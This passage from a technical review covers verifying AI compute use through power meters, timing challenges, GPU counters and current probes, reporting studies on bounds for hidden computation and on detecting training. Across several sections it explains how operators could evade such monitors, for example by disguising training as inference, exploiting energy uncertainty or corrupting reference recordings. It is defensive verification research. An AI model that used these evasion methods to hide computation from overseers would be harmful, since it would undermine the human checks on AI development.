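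- **A separate guard processor.** A second processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure monitors all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. The enclosure is easier to protect, but everything depends on one device, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.
- **Existing counters.** Engineers adapt the performance counters already on chips such as the H100. This is the cheapest option and the weakest against a dishonest operator, because the counters are accessible through firmware and exist for debugging.

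The assessment suggests using adapted counters for domestic rules when companies cooperate, and the guard processor for checking international agreements. It cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to enter use. An agreement made before then would have to cover large numbers of chips without a meter.

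### Timing a chip that nobody trusts

For chips without a trustworthy meter, Monfared and colleagues propose a different approach. The verifier sends the chip a task that it can't have prepared for, then measures how long the answer takes. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer should come late. They study four such tasks:

- **Hash puzzles.** The GPU tries random inputs until one gives a hash below a set target. The hash needs a lot of memory, so the task competes with other work for both memory and computing. Luck plays a large part in the solution time, so the verifier needs many samples.
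- **Sequential calculations.** The GPU repeatedly squares large numbers. Each step depends on the previous one, so extra processors can't shorten the chain. The timing is more predictable than for hash puzzles, and mainly shows pressure on the general-purpose cores.
- **Matrix multiplications.** The GPU multiplies large matrices on its tensor cores, which most AI work also uses. The verifier checks the answer by multiplying it by random vectors, which takes far less work than repeating the calculation. Five such checks leave at most a 1-in-32 chance of accepting a wrong answer.
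- **Memory checks.** The verifier fills much of the GPU's memory with random data. At unpredictable times it asks for a hash that requires reading the data in a random order. If the operator has moved the data to the server's ordinary memory to make room for a model, the answer takes longer.

In the experiments, running a language model on the same GPU delayed the answers. Monfared and colleagues tested the first two tasks on a T4, an older and smaller Nvidia chip, and the matrix task on an H100. On the T4, a model that used 9 gigabytes of memory slowed the hash puzzles more than one that used 2. Larger models also caused longer delays on the H100.

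The memory check gave the clearest result. With 60 gigabytes of random data on an H100, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's memory instead of the GPU's. Loading a 72-billion-parameter model pushed some of the random data out of the GPU's memory, which caused a visible delay.

The first three tasks use a noticeable amount of power and slow legitimate work if they run continuously. If they run only occasionally, an operator could pause a hidden job whenever a task arrives. The memory check uses little power and computing time, but it occupies memory permanently. The weights of the example facility's model take up 50 of each H100's 80 gigabytes, so the model couldn't share a chip with 60 gigabytes of random data.

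The check therefore seems best suited to chips that the operator declares idle. The example facility's ledger listed 400,000 idle chip-hours, and filling those chips' memory with random data would leave no room for a large hidden model. A small model could still fit in the 20 gigabytes that the tested version left free. A verifier could fill more of the memory, or add matrix tasks to look for competing work.

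An operator could also have another chip answer the challenge. Monfared and colleagues describe a way to identify a chip's model from tiny rounding differences in its arithmetic, but the method can't distinguish one H100 from another. They accept answers from an identical chip, but a verifier looking for hidden work can't, because a spare H100 could answer for a busy one. Challenging all the supposedly idle chips at once would make this harder, provided the operator has no unlisted chips available.

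If a chip is untrusted, a correct, on-time answer is evidence that suitable hardware was available at that moment. A late answer could come from hidden work, declared work or a slow network. Monfared and colleagues set no threshold for a suspicious delay and give no rates of false alarms or missed jobs. They describe the timings as indicators of use and do not claim that the timings prove what a chip was doing.

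## How much hidden computation a power reading leaves possible

Even if the operator can't falsify the power meter, the verifier still has to convert joules into operations. Kimpson and colleagues (published October 2026, revised November) analyzed how well a verifier can do this when the operator is trying to hide some of the work. For one A100 running declared 16-bit work, they found that a power reading could leave room for hidden operations equal to 116% of the chip's 16-bit capacity. The figure falls to 5.9% under several further conditions, one of which no verifier can meet today.

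The *covert-compute bound*, β, is the largest amount of hidden computation that the power reading can't rule out, as a fraction of the chip's peak capacity in the declared number format. It can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a format with fewer bits, in which the chip does more operations per second. The analysis assumes that nobody has tampered with the meter, that its random errors average out, and that the declared work really ran.

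### Why one energy total fits many operation totals

The starting point is the power model described earlier:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

Energy per operation is usually measured in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. A chip that does a trillion operations per second at 1 pJ each uses 1 watt to do them.

Kimpson and colleagues measured both 1.10 and 2.19 pJ per operation on an A100 doing 16-bit multiplication. Suppose a verifier subtracts the overhead from a power reading and finds that an A100 used 144 watts for arithmetic. The chip could have done 66 trillion operations per second at 2.19 pJ each or 131 trillion at 1.10 pJ each, and the meter reading would be the same.

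The energy used per operation varies because a chip computes by switching transistors, and each switch moves a small electric charge. The energy depends on how many transistors switch and on the square of the voltage. Clock speed matters only indirectly, because faster clocks need higher voltages. At the same voltage, a chip that runs twice as fast uses twice the power for arithmetic but also finishes twice as many operations in the same time.

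To measure the range, Kimpson and colleagues ran the same matrix multiplication of about 17 billion operations in 60 combinations of number format, input values and memory access. They read the energy from the chip's cumulative counter.

| What varies | Extremes | Highest cost ÷ lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 32-bit numbers and 8-bit integers | 13.5 |
| Values being multiplied | Patterns that flip every bit, and all zeros | 1.88 |
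| Memory access | Data from main memory, and data already in the chip's cache | 1.04 |
| Voltage | 10% above and below normal | About 1.5 (assumed) |

Among the combinations, 8-bit zeros used the least energy, at 0.786 pJ per operation, and 32-bit numbers with bit-flipping patterns used the most, at 19.5 pJ, about 25 times as much. Multiplying the three measured factors gives 26.5, close to that ratio, so the factors act almost independently.

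Number format has by far the largest effect because shorter numbers need less circuitry. An operator can sometimes change format without changing the answer. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) describes replacing a 32-bit matrix multiplication with several 16-bit ones. On Nvidia's GB200, the replacement was about 40% more energy-efficient for large matrices. A verifier who assumed the ordinary 32-bit method would overestimate the energy the job needed.

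Input values affect power because a circuit uses energy mainly when its bits change. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) proposes the same explanation for the extra power that processors use on random inputs. In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse (2024) changed only the values in a matrix multiplication and found that an A100's power varied by up to 38%, although each multiplication took the same time. They saw similar trends on the older V100 and the newer H100.

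Memory access made little difference here because a large matrix multiplication does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it loads. Reading main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as reading on-chip memory, so Kimpson and colleagues expect a much wider range for work that mostly moves data. Decode mostly moves data, so 1.04 is probably far too narrow for a site that mainly generates text.

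They didn't measure the effect of voltage, because they couldn't fix the clock on the computing cluster they used. Their factor of 1.5 comes from general knowledge of chips: voltage can typically move about 10% either way, and (1.1 ÷ 0.9)² is about 1.5. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a literature review, cites a study that suggests this is reasonable. In that study, lowering an A100's power limit from 250 to 150 watts cut the energy used for inference by about a third. Inference therefore used about 1.5 times as much energy at the higher limit as at the lower one, although this comparison covers the whole chip's energy, including overhead.

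### The energy limit

Hidden work can only add to energy use, so the verifier looks for readings that are too high. An honest operator's reading could be as high as the most energy the declared operations could plausibly use, plus the highest plausible overhead, so the verifier can only flag readings above that threshold. Kimpson and colleagues found that operations on ordinary random values use nearly as much energy as operations on patterns designed to flip every bit, so the verifier can't lower the threshold much without accusing honest operators.

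The declared work may have cost much less than the threshold allows. If it ran at its lowest cost, with overhead also at its lowest, the unused part of the allowance could power hidden work:

spare energy = declared operations × (highest cost − lowest cost) + uncertainty in overhead

Dividing the spare energy by the least energy that a hidden operation can add gives the greatest number of hidden operations. Dividing again by peak capacity turns that number into a fraction. This is the first of the two limits in the full formula:

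$$\beta(h) = \min\left[\,h\,\frac{r_{\text{hi}} - r_{\text{lo}}}{r_{\text{cov}}} + \frac{\Delta E_0}{r_{\text{cov}}\,C_{\max}},\;\; (1-h)\,\gamma\,\right]$$

The table puts subscripts in brackets. Its values are for an A100 with declared work in 16-bit format and hidden work in 8-bit integers.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *h* | Declared operations as a fraction of peak capacity | The operator chooses it |
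| *r* (hi) | Highest plausible energy per declared operation | 2.19 pJ |
| *r* (lo) | Lowest plausible energy per declared operation | 1.10 pJ |
| *r* (cov) | Least energy that one hidden operation adds | 0.51 pJ |
| Δ*E*₀ | Highest minus lowest plausible overhead energy | 41.2 watts × length of the period |
| *C* (max) | Peak capacity over the period, in the declared format | 312 trillion operations per second × length of the period |
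| *γ* | Peak speed in the hidden format ÷ peak speed in the declared format | 2 |

The range of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ covers only 16-bit work. Using it assumes that the verifier can separately confirm that the declared work ran in 16-bit format. Without that check, a declared operation could use anywhere from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ, and the energy limit would rule out very little hidden computation.

To measure the overhead, Kimpson and colleagues took 25 power readings of the chip while it was doing no arithmetic. The lowest was 62.9 watts, before any program had opened the GPU. The highest was 96.2 watts, just after a heavy calculation, and power fell to 76.5 watts over the next four readings. They included the brief peak because an operator could leave a chip in that state. They then allowed for a 5% meter error at each end, which widened the range to 41.2 watts, from 59.8 to 101.0.

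A chip that is switched on already draws idle power, so the energy attributed to a hidden operation should include only what that operation adds. To measure this, Kimpson and colleagues ran a fixed 16-bit job at the start of a ten-second period, added varying amounts of other work, and left the chip idle for the remaining time. Total energy rose almost linearly with the number of added operations, by 0.53 pJ per operation for 8-bit zeros and 0.77 pJ for 16-bit zeros. Dividing total energy by total operations would have overstated the energy per operation by 0.26 to 0.39 pJ and made the bound on hidden computation too low.

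The bound uses the lower ends of the 95% confidence ranges, 0.51 and 0.76 pJ. It holds even if power doesn't rise linearly with every kind of work, as long as each hidden operation adds at least the assumed minimum energy.

### The capacity limit and the worst case

Hidden work is limited by the chip's time as well as by energy. If the declared work used a fraction *h* of peak capacity, it took at least that fraction of the period, leaving at most 1 − *h* for hidden work. An A100 does twice as many operations per second with 8-bit integers as with 16-bit numbers, so the number of hidden 8-bit operations could be up to 2 × (1 − *h*) times the number of 16-bit operations the chip could do in the whole period.

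More declared work creates more doubt about energy but leaves less time for hidden work. With the A100 values, the two limits are:

| Declared work, as a share of peak | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β (the lower limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 15% | 0.58 | 1.70 | 0.58 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 75% | 1.86 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 2.29 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The worst case lies where the rising energy limit meets the falling capacity limit. The energy limit is a straight line with slope *s* = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.14. It starts at *b* = 41.2 ÷ (0.51 × 312) ≈ 0.26. Setting it equal to the capacity limit gives:

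$$h^* = \frac{\gamma - b}{s + \gamma} \approx 0.42, \qquad \beta^* = \gamma\,\frac{s + b}{s + \gamma} \approx 1.16$$

Calculating in watts gives the same result. At 42% of peak, the declared work is 131 trillion operations per second. An uncertainty of 1.09 pJ per operation leaves 143 watts unexplained, and the overhead adds another 41. At 0.51 pJ each, those 184 watts could power about 361 trillion hidden operations per second. The remaining 58% of the time has room for about 362 trillion. Dividing either number by the chip's 16-bit peak of 312 trillion gives 1.16.

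An operator could reach the worst case with ordinary training, because 42% is close to the utilisation assumed for the example facility's training run. The 15% row matches the earlier example, in which the chips generated tokens all month and had no spare time. The formula still counts them as free for 85% of the month, as if they had done the declared work at full speed and then stopped. A good estimate of how long the declared work took would therefore lower the bound.

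The capacity limit is also generous because it is based on published peak speeds. The test programs reached only 247 trillion operations per second in 16-bit and 308 trillion in 8-bit. Using those speeds instead lowers the worst case from 1.16 to 0.91. Kimpson and colleagues kept the published peaks because a determined operator might have better software.

The figure of 1.16 is an upper bound because it assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work can all use as little power as possible in the same period, and nobody has shown that one chip can do this. Kimpson and colleagues demonstrated on a real A100 that an operator could hide at least 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Even the lower figure is too high for a power meter to be useful alone.

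### What else the verifier would need to know

Additional knowledge can reduce the uncertainty about declared work or overhead. In the table, each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Added condition | Effect on the formula | Upper bound on β |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work ran in 16-bit format | Declared operations cost 1.10 to 2.19 pJ | 1.16 |
| Verifier observes the clock and memory access | Removes uncertainty about voltage and data movement | Not calculated |
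| Verifier re-executes the declared work | Uncertainty per declared operation falls from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in the measured transformer blocks | Minimum cost rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout | Uncertainty in overhead falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

The verifier can run the declared work again on its own hardware, which is called re-execution, to learn which values the chips multiplied. It can then measure how much energy that work uses, without allowing for every possible input. Some error remains because the verifier's chips differ from the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assume an error of 0.05 pJ per operation, which gives a bound of 0.34.

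The bound reaches its worst case, 0.34, when declared work takes up 83% of capacity, which is more than most operators achieve. At 40% the bound is still 0.30, because most of it then comes from uncertainty about overhead.

### Why the clock matters

Re-execution works this well only if the verifier knows how fast the operator's chips ran. The verifier might re-run a job at a high clock and voltage and measure 2.19 pJ per operation. If the operator ran it at a lower voltage, the actual energy use could have been 1.5 times lower, or about 1.46 pJ per operation. The uncertainty is then 0.73 pJ per operation instead of 0.05, and the formula gives a bound of 0.99. Kimpson and colleagues also conclude that re-execution leaves the bound near 1 if the clock isn't observed.

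Operators have ordinary reasons to change the clock speed, such as saving energy, so an unexpected setting would not itself be suspicious. *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) explains that users of Nvidia and AMD chips can choose a clock speed but can't set the voltage directly. The highest speeds use the most power. In *GreenLLM* (2025), an A100 reading prompts used the least energy at 0.95–1.05 gigahertz, well below its maximum of 1.41. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) found that an H100, rated at 700 watts, did the most work per joule when its power was limited to 300 watts for running a language model and 400 watts for training one.

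Response times may not reveal the clock setting either. *Characterizing LLM Inference Energy-Performance Tradeoffs across Workloads and GPU Scaling* (2025) tested five language models at seven clock speeds and found that the speed of decoding, the step that generates text, barely depended on the clock. An operator could therefore slow the clock during decoding to save energy, and customers would hardly notice.

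Kimpson and colleagues name three ways to learn the clock speed, none of which is ready to use. The chip could sign its own clock readings, the facility could lock every chip to one speed, or an antenna beside the rack could pick up the circuits' switching frequency. Once a verifier knows the clock speed, it can look up the voltage in the chip's specifications.

The unobserved clock also makes the figure of 1.16 less certain. During the measurements of declared work, the A100's clock stayed between 1.335 and 1.410 gigahertz, above the range where *GreenLLM* found the lowest energy use. If a lower voltage cut the energy per operation by the full factor of 1.5, both for the hidden operations and for the declared operations that use the least energy, the formula would give about 1.5 instead of 1.16. That is probably too high, since a chip at low voltage can't also run at its peak speed, but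 the true figure could still be above 1.16, which would favour the operator.

### How cheap useful hidden work can be

The largest reduction after re-execution, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from assuming that the hidden work is useful to the operator. The original minimum of 0.51 pJ came from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing an operator would want to hide. To get a more realistic figure, Kimpson and colleagues took one *transformer block*, the type of layer that makes up most of a language model, from the small model Pythia-6.9B. They converted it to 8-bit integers and ran it on real text.

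They tested two versions of the block with different amounts of 16-bit attention. Each extra operation used 2.54 pJ in one version and 3.21 pJ in the other. At 2.53 pJ, the lower end of the confidence range for the lower figure, each spare joule could power about a fifth as many hidden operations as before.

Two versions of one layer are weak evidence for a general minimum on the power that useful work needs, and Kimpson and colleagues present the result as a case study. Gregersen and colleagues found that computing with sorted or sparse matrices uses less power, and they suggest rearranging a model's weights to save energy. If such methods work at scale, the minimum would fall for honest and dishonest operators alike. The bound of 0.071 therefore depends on what an operator might want to hide, and a verifier can't learn that from a better meter.

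One could instead assume that hidden work uses 16-bit numbers. Kimpson and colleagues consider this reasonable if the concern is secret training of a frontier model, because they regard training with 8-bit integers as unworkable. This assumption raises the minimum energy to 0.76 pJ and reduces γ to 1, which lowers the bound from 1.16 to 0.66 without re-execution and from 0.34 to 0.23 with it.

A treaty verifier's assumption that hidden training runs at the 16-bit speed looks weaker for newer chips, which also support 8-bit floating-point numbers. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) describe a system for Nvidia's B300 chips that does much of its training arithmetic in an 8-bit format and keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights. They tested it on models with up to 1.2 trillion parameters.

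The last row of the table removes the coldest overhead readings, because a chip that has been working all period can't have been in its pre-startup state. This raises the lowest plausible overhead to 69.7 watts and lowers the bound to 0.059. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of the remaining bound. If a trusted instrument measured overhead directly, leaving only an error of about 8.5 watts, the bound would fall to 0.030.

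### How far the result extends

All the energy values come from one chip model, one driver version and one cluster. The formula applies to other chips, but each needs new measurements. A B200, for example, also works with 4-bit numbers. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) reports measured speeds of about 1,930 trillion operations per second in 16-bit and 7,700 trillion in 4-bit, so γ could be about 4. The headline bound would rise from 1.16 to 1.56 if every other value stayed as on the A100, though in practice those values would change too.

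Kimpson and colleagues took their energy readings from the A100's built-in counter, which they trusted as a laboratory instrument. Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for this counter on the A100, so they used the 5% tolerance given in Nvidia's documentation for much older chips. They also don't know whether the counter has the sampling gap that Yang and colleagues found in the ordinary power readings. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) treats the gap as a problem for this counter too, and calls the counter unreliable when used without correction.

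An external meter wouldn't depend on the operator's chip, but it would also record fans, conversion losses and other power use, making the overhead more uncertain. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) used simple regression to predict a whole system's energy from GPU readings alone, with an average error of 28% to 44%, depending on the language model. Even another 10 watts of uncertainty per chip would raise the bound at the bottom of the table from 0.059 back to about 0.071.

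The evidence for the assumed re-execution error of 0.05 pJ is also limited. Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s of the same model and found differences of 2–3%, equivalent to 0.02–0.04 pJ. With those errors, the bound in the re-execution row would be 0.29 to 0.32. Gregersen and colleagues found that an A100's power sometimes changed by up to 10 watts when their cloud provider moved them to another machine, which they attributed to differences between individual chips.

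Larger fleets may vary more. In *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022) analyzed more than 18,800 hours of data from GPU clusters and found that performance varied by 8% on average, and by as much as 22%, among chips of the same model in the same cluster. Speed isn't the same as energy per operation, but four A100s are probably too few to represent a data center. If the verifier had to use a different type of chip, Kimpson and colleagues suggest the error might be 0.2 pJ, which would raise the bound from 0.34 to about 0.54.

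They also give no bound for many chips behind one meter. For example, one A100 might be fully occupied with declared work while another is idle. If each has its own meter, the formula gives 0 for the busy chip, because it has no free time, and 0.26 for the idle chip, because it has little spare energy. If they share a meter, the uncertainty about the busy chip's energy use could leave enough spare energy to fill the idle chip with hidden 8-bit work, equal to twice the 16-bit capacity of one A100.

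This example assumes identical chips and one declared format. A real operator can divide work among thousands of chips in different ways and use several formats. Kimpson and colleagues leave this general case as an open problem. Until someone solves it, multiplying β by a facility's total capacity gives only a rough estimate of how much computation could be hidden there.

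## Recognising training and inference from power, counters and heat

The covert-compute bound uses only the total energy over a period. A meter that takes several readings a second also shows how the power rose and fell, and training, prefill and decode produce different patterns. A verifier who can recognise these patterns can tell what kind of work the chips did, which the energy total doesn't show.

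### Why training has a rhythm

A training run repeats the same step many thousands of times. Each step consists of a forward pass, a backward pass and an *optimiser update*, which applies the calculated changes to the weights. The update mostly reads and writes memory, so the chip briefly draws less power. Inference has only the forward pass.

Training on many chips adds another dip in power. Each chip has processed different text, so the chips must combine their results before the update, and all of them wait for the slowest. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) draws on published measurements in which the whole cycle takes about a second, computing takes up 55–80% of it, and power falls by about 30% while the chips synchronise. If the example facility's 10,000 chips drew 5 megawatts in total, their power would drop by about 1.5 megawatts roughly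 once a second.

The run's *cadence* is the rate at which its steps repeat. It drifts because an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow every step for seconds or hours. It is also much fainter on a single chip, which has no other chips to wait for. Kimpson and colleagues found that the cadence changed the power draw of one A100 by only a few watts out of about 370.

Decode also runs in steps, but the mix of requests keeps changing, so its power draw varies without a fixed period. Prefill causes short bursts of high power draw when prompts arrive.

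Sustained prefill is the hardest kind of inference to distinguish from training, because it closely resembles a forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports tests of 286 deliberately difficult configurations on an H100, none of which included training. In 101 of them (35%), the number of operations per byte read from memory was in the range typical of training. A verifier therefore has to look at how the signal changes over time rather than rely on averages.

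### Classifiers and signature checks

To build a *classifier*, the verifier records training, inference and other work, usually on its own chips, labels the recordings and trains software to tell them apart. For a *signature check*, the verifier records the operator's declared workloads and later flags anything that looks different, so it needs no examples of forbidden work.

| | Classifier | Signature check |
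|---|---|---|
| Learns from | Labelled examples, including training | Recordings of declared work |
| Meaning of an alarm | The work looks like training | The work doesn't look like anything declared |
| Usual place of recording | The verifier's chips | The operator's chips |
| Main weakness | Disguises and honest work missing from the examples | Incomplete or corrupted recordings |

Scher and Thiergart described both approaches. Baker and colleagues suggested combining them, with the verifier recording the declared workloads on its own hardware and assuming that the signatures will carry over to the operator's chips.

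A signature check is better than a classifier for finding missing log entries, because the verifier wants to know about any undeclared work. A classifier is suitable when an agreement restricts only training.

### Reading the current into one chip

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tests a classifier on recordings from a *Rogowski coil*, a loop of wire that senses changes in current, clamped around the cables that power an H200. A verifier can read the coil without using the operator's software. The 930 recordings each last five seconds, at about 10 million samples per second. Of these, 680 cover 17 downloadable language models, each doing inference and three kinds of training. The other 250 cover non-AI work and an idle chip.

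The classifier is a *random forest*, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It first classifies whether a recording shows AI work and, if so, whether that work is training or inference. On language models it had not seen before, it was right 97% of the time. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

The optimiser update was the clearest sign of training. A much slower probe would also have worked, because nearly all of the signal lies below 20,000 cycles per second. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate in steps to as little as a 256th of the original, accuracy stayed between 92% and 97%.

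In all the inference recordings, the models only read text and generated none. This made the test harder in one way, because each model's training and inference recordings differed only in the task. But it left out decode, the stage that generates text, which takes up much of the time on a server that handles customer requests.

The researchers also made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four different ways. They trained the classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48–88% for the hardest, depending on the language model. Adding a rule that detects the brief power dip of an optimiser update raised this to at least 98%. The rule also added some false alarms on recordings the researchers hadn't used to tune it. The disguises slowed training by 28–69% in the language models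 for which the researchers report the effect on speed.

### Nine counters on nine types of chip

Putting a probe on every chip would be expensive, but the chips already have counters. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of them once a second: two measures of utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data flowing in and out. They collected about 117 GPU-hours of readings from nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200.

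Their classifier, also a random forest, correctly separated training from everything else 98.2% of the time, using 30 seconds of readings. For undisguised work, it transferred well to new hardware. When they trained it on eight types of GPU and tested it on the ninth, it scored above 99% every time. Training it on just one type was less reliable, and classifiers trained on consumer cards often scored below 50% on data-center chips.

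Over five rounds, the researchers invented disguises to defeat the classifier and then retrained it, ending up with 20 families of disguise. The final classifier caught every disguise from its training. When they left out each family in turn during training, the classifier still caught at least 90% of the omitted family's runs for 15 of the 20 families. The lowest rate was 43%, for a disguise whose designers had studied an earlier version of the classifier. An operator would presumably use a new disguise, so the results for omitted families are more relevant.

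Disguises that spread training over several GPUs were easier to detect, at 99.6% or more, probably because the chips have to exchange data. This is encouraging for detecting large training runs, although the tests used at most eight GPUs in one server.

The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the non-training work as training. If a verifier applied it to the example facility's 10,000 chips while none was training, it would flag about 300, nearly five times the number the engineer used. The verifier would have to wait for repeated flags on the same chips, or for many chips to show the same pattern at once.

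The method also relies on counter readings that the operator can't falsify. Rahman and Tajdari say the minimum requirements are a protected way to read the counters, a signed connection to the verifier and checks on the monitoring software. An external meter can also help. On a desktop computer, they compared the GPU's power reading with a meter at the wall socket. The rest of the computer drew 68–80 watts during ordinary work and 180–230 watts during some disguised runs, and the GPU's counters recorded none of the increase.

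Recognition can also help confirm declared training, in case an operator pads the log with training that never happened. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes a check fitted only to power readings from training Llama models. In tests on a single GPU, training runs of Qwen, another family of language models, looked similar to the Llama runs, while inference and the training of an image model looked clearly different.

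### Checking a chip against its declared work

Most of these classifiers' failures came from disguises missing from their training data. A signature check does not need to learn disguises. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested one on an H200 with the same kind of coil. The 23.4 hours of recordings covered declared work (decode, prefill and idle), undisguised training, training under five disguises, and non-AI work. All the AI work used one small language model with 168 million parameters.

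The check divides the signal into five-second windows and scores each one with an *isolation forest*. This algorithm repeatedly splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate each window from the rest. Unusual windows need fewer splits and get higher scores. Kimpson fitted the forest to declared work only, then set the threshold so that 5% of windows in separate recordings of decode and idle exceeded it. The monitor starts an alarm only when three of five successive windows exceed the threshold, so a single odd window does not trigger one.

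On the test day, he hid 188 complete episodes of training inside declared inference, each lasting five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, but all 188 used the same disguise, and an alarm was already on when 47 of them began. The check also flagged at least 99.9% of windows for every disguise, but most of that evidence comes from recordings made during development.

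The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The alarm came while the chip was idle, which it was for 8.35 of those hours. The chip ran declared inference for only 0.475 hours (about 29 minutes). The monitor raised no false alarms in that time, which is consistent with a true rate as high as 6.3 false alarms per hour of inference.

Even the measured rate of one false alarm per 8.35 idle hours would be a problem at a large site, because 10,000 idle chips would produce about 1,200 false alarms an hour. A verifier could limit its investigations to a random sample of alarms, or to alarms that last many minutes, but the second option would miss short jobs.

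The gap between declared and other work was also narrow. Declared windows scored from 0.39 to 0.68, while hidden training, open training and non-AI work scored from 0.66 to 0.71. The threshold was 0.629, and the lowest score in the hidden run that looked most like declared work was 0.658. A slightly different set of recordings for setting the threshold could have moved it to 0.641, which would still have narrowly caught that run.

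Hidden training and non-AI work get similar scores, so the score doesn't distinguish them. The monitor was correctly in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. It also flagged a training run that discarded every update and so never changed the model. An alarm is therefore a reason to ask the operator what ran, much like an anomaly in a nuclear inspection.

For comparison, Kimpson ran a classifier on the same chip. The classifier had been fitted to recordings of the declared work and of training. It also detected all 188 episodes, but it raised three false alarms in the 29 minutes of inference.

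Classifiers built from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings did worse on the new chip. A version trained on examples of disguised training caught the three hidden runs that Kimpson used as a test, but it also labelled every window of honest prefill as training. The version trained without those examples flagged only 2.4% of prefill windows, but it missed one of the three hidden runs completely. Kimpson's equipment differed from Gargiulo and Kulp's, which may partly explain these results. But training a classifier to catch disguises may also make it flag honest work that resembles training.

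### When the reference recording is wrong

The *reference* is the set of recordings of declared work that a signature check depends on. In Kimpson's design, it consists of fit recordings, which determine what the monitor treats as normal, and threshold recordings, which determine how unusual a window must be before the monitor flags it.

He deliberately spoiled each part and ran the monitor again. A failure is *loud* if it raises alarms on declared work, so the verifier can see that something is wrong. It is *silent* if the monitor misses hidden training and raises no such alarms.

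| Reference | Result | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Detects all 188 episodes | None |
| Idle and prefill missing from both parts | In alarm for 99.97% of declared idle time | Loud |
| Idle and prefill missing from the fit, idle present in the threshold recordings | Misses all 188 episodes | Silent |
| Training makes up 5% of the threshold recordings | Flags none of the hidden run closest to declared work | Silent |
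| Training makes up 7% of the fit recordings | Flags none of an ordinary training run | Silent |

Inspectors could produce the result in the third row by accident. Suppose they fit the forest on decode recordings alone but set the threshold using both decode and idle. Idle windows get high scores because the fit included none. The threshold must let 95% of the recordings used to set it pass, so it rises from 0.629 to 0.786. Training windows score below the new threshold, so they pass too. The monitor would raise no alarms on decode or idle, so it would appear to work perfectly.

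To find such failures, the verifier can run a known training job and check whether the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged 100% of the windows of open training, and the blinded monitor in the third row flagged 0.17%, so one test job would have exposed the failure.

The same test doesn't reveal every silent failure. When 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold contained training, the monitor still flagged more than 99.6% of open training but missed the better-hidden run entirely. Open training scores well above the declared work, so it can exceed a raised threshold that hidden training doesn't reach. The verifier needs test jobs that resemble declared work as closely as the hidden work might, so even a signature check needs some realistic examples of hidden training.

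Kimpson recommends that the verifier watch the reference recordings being made and make sure the operator can't train at the same time. He compares this to checking nuclear warheads against a template, where inspectors must first confirm that the template is a real warhead. The verifier should also record on several days. A reference built from about four minutes of decode on one day flagged 29% of decode windows from other days, while the full reference, recorded over several days, flagged under 1%.

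Every declared workload has to be in the reference. Kimpson's reference had only three entries, all for one model. A cloud company might run hundreds of models for customers who change their software every week, and nobody knows how well the check would work with a reference large enough to cover them.

### Finding the cadence at the facility's meter

A meter on a building's supply avoids the need for a probe on every chip, but it records the combined power of thousands of chips. The training cadence is useful here because the power draw of synchronised chips rises and falls together. Kimpson and colleagues built a detector for this cadence and tested it on simulated readings, since operators don't publish detailed power measurements.

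The detector works on five minutes of readings at a time. It divides them into 36 overlapping slices of 16 seconds and measures how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. In a single slice, a training run's cadence may be hard to tell from noise. Over 36 slices, it forms a line that moves slowly up or down. A method called *Viterbi tracking*, which physicists also use in searches for gravitational waves, finds the best such line:

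$$V = \frac{1}{N}\,\max_{\text{paths}}\left[\,\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j(k_j) \;-\; \lambda\sum_{j=2}^{N} \left|k_j - k_{j-1}\right|\,\right]$$

A path picks one frequency step *k* in each of the *N* slices. *L* is the logarithm of the power at that frequency divided by the median for the slice, so a strong oscillation adds to the score. The second sum subtracts *λ*, set to 1, for each step of 0.0625 cycles per second that the path moves between slices. This penalty is much smaller for a slowly drifting cadence than for a path that jumps between random peaks. The detector reports training if *V* exceeds a level that only 1% of simulated honest observations reach.

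At that false-alarm rate, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, even when the cadence drifted a great deal. This was within four percentage points of the theoretical best. A simpler test for one fixed frequency detected 98% with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift.

Two meter readings a second were enough for detection, provided that each reading averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A billing meter that reports every few minutes would show no cadence.

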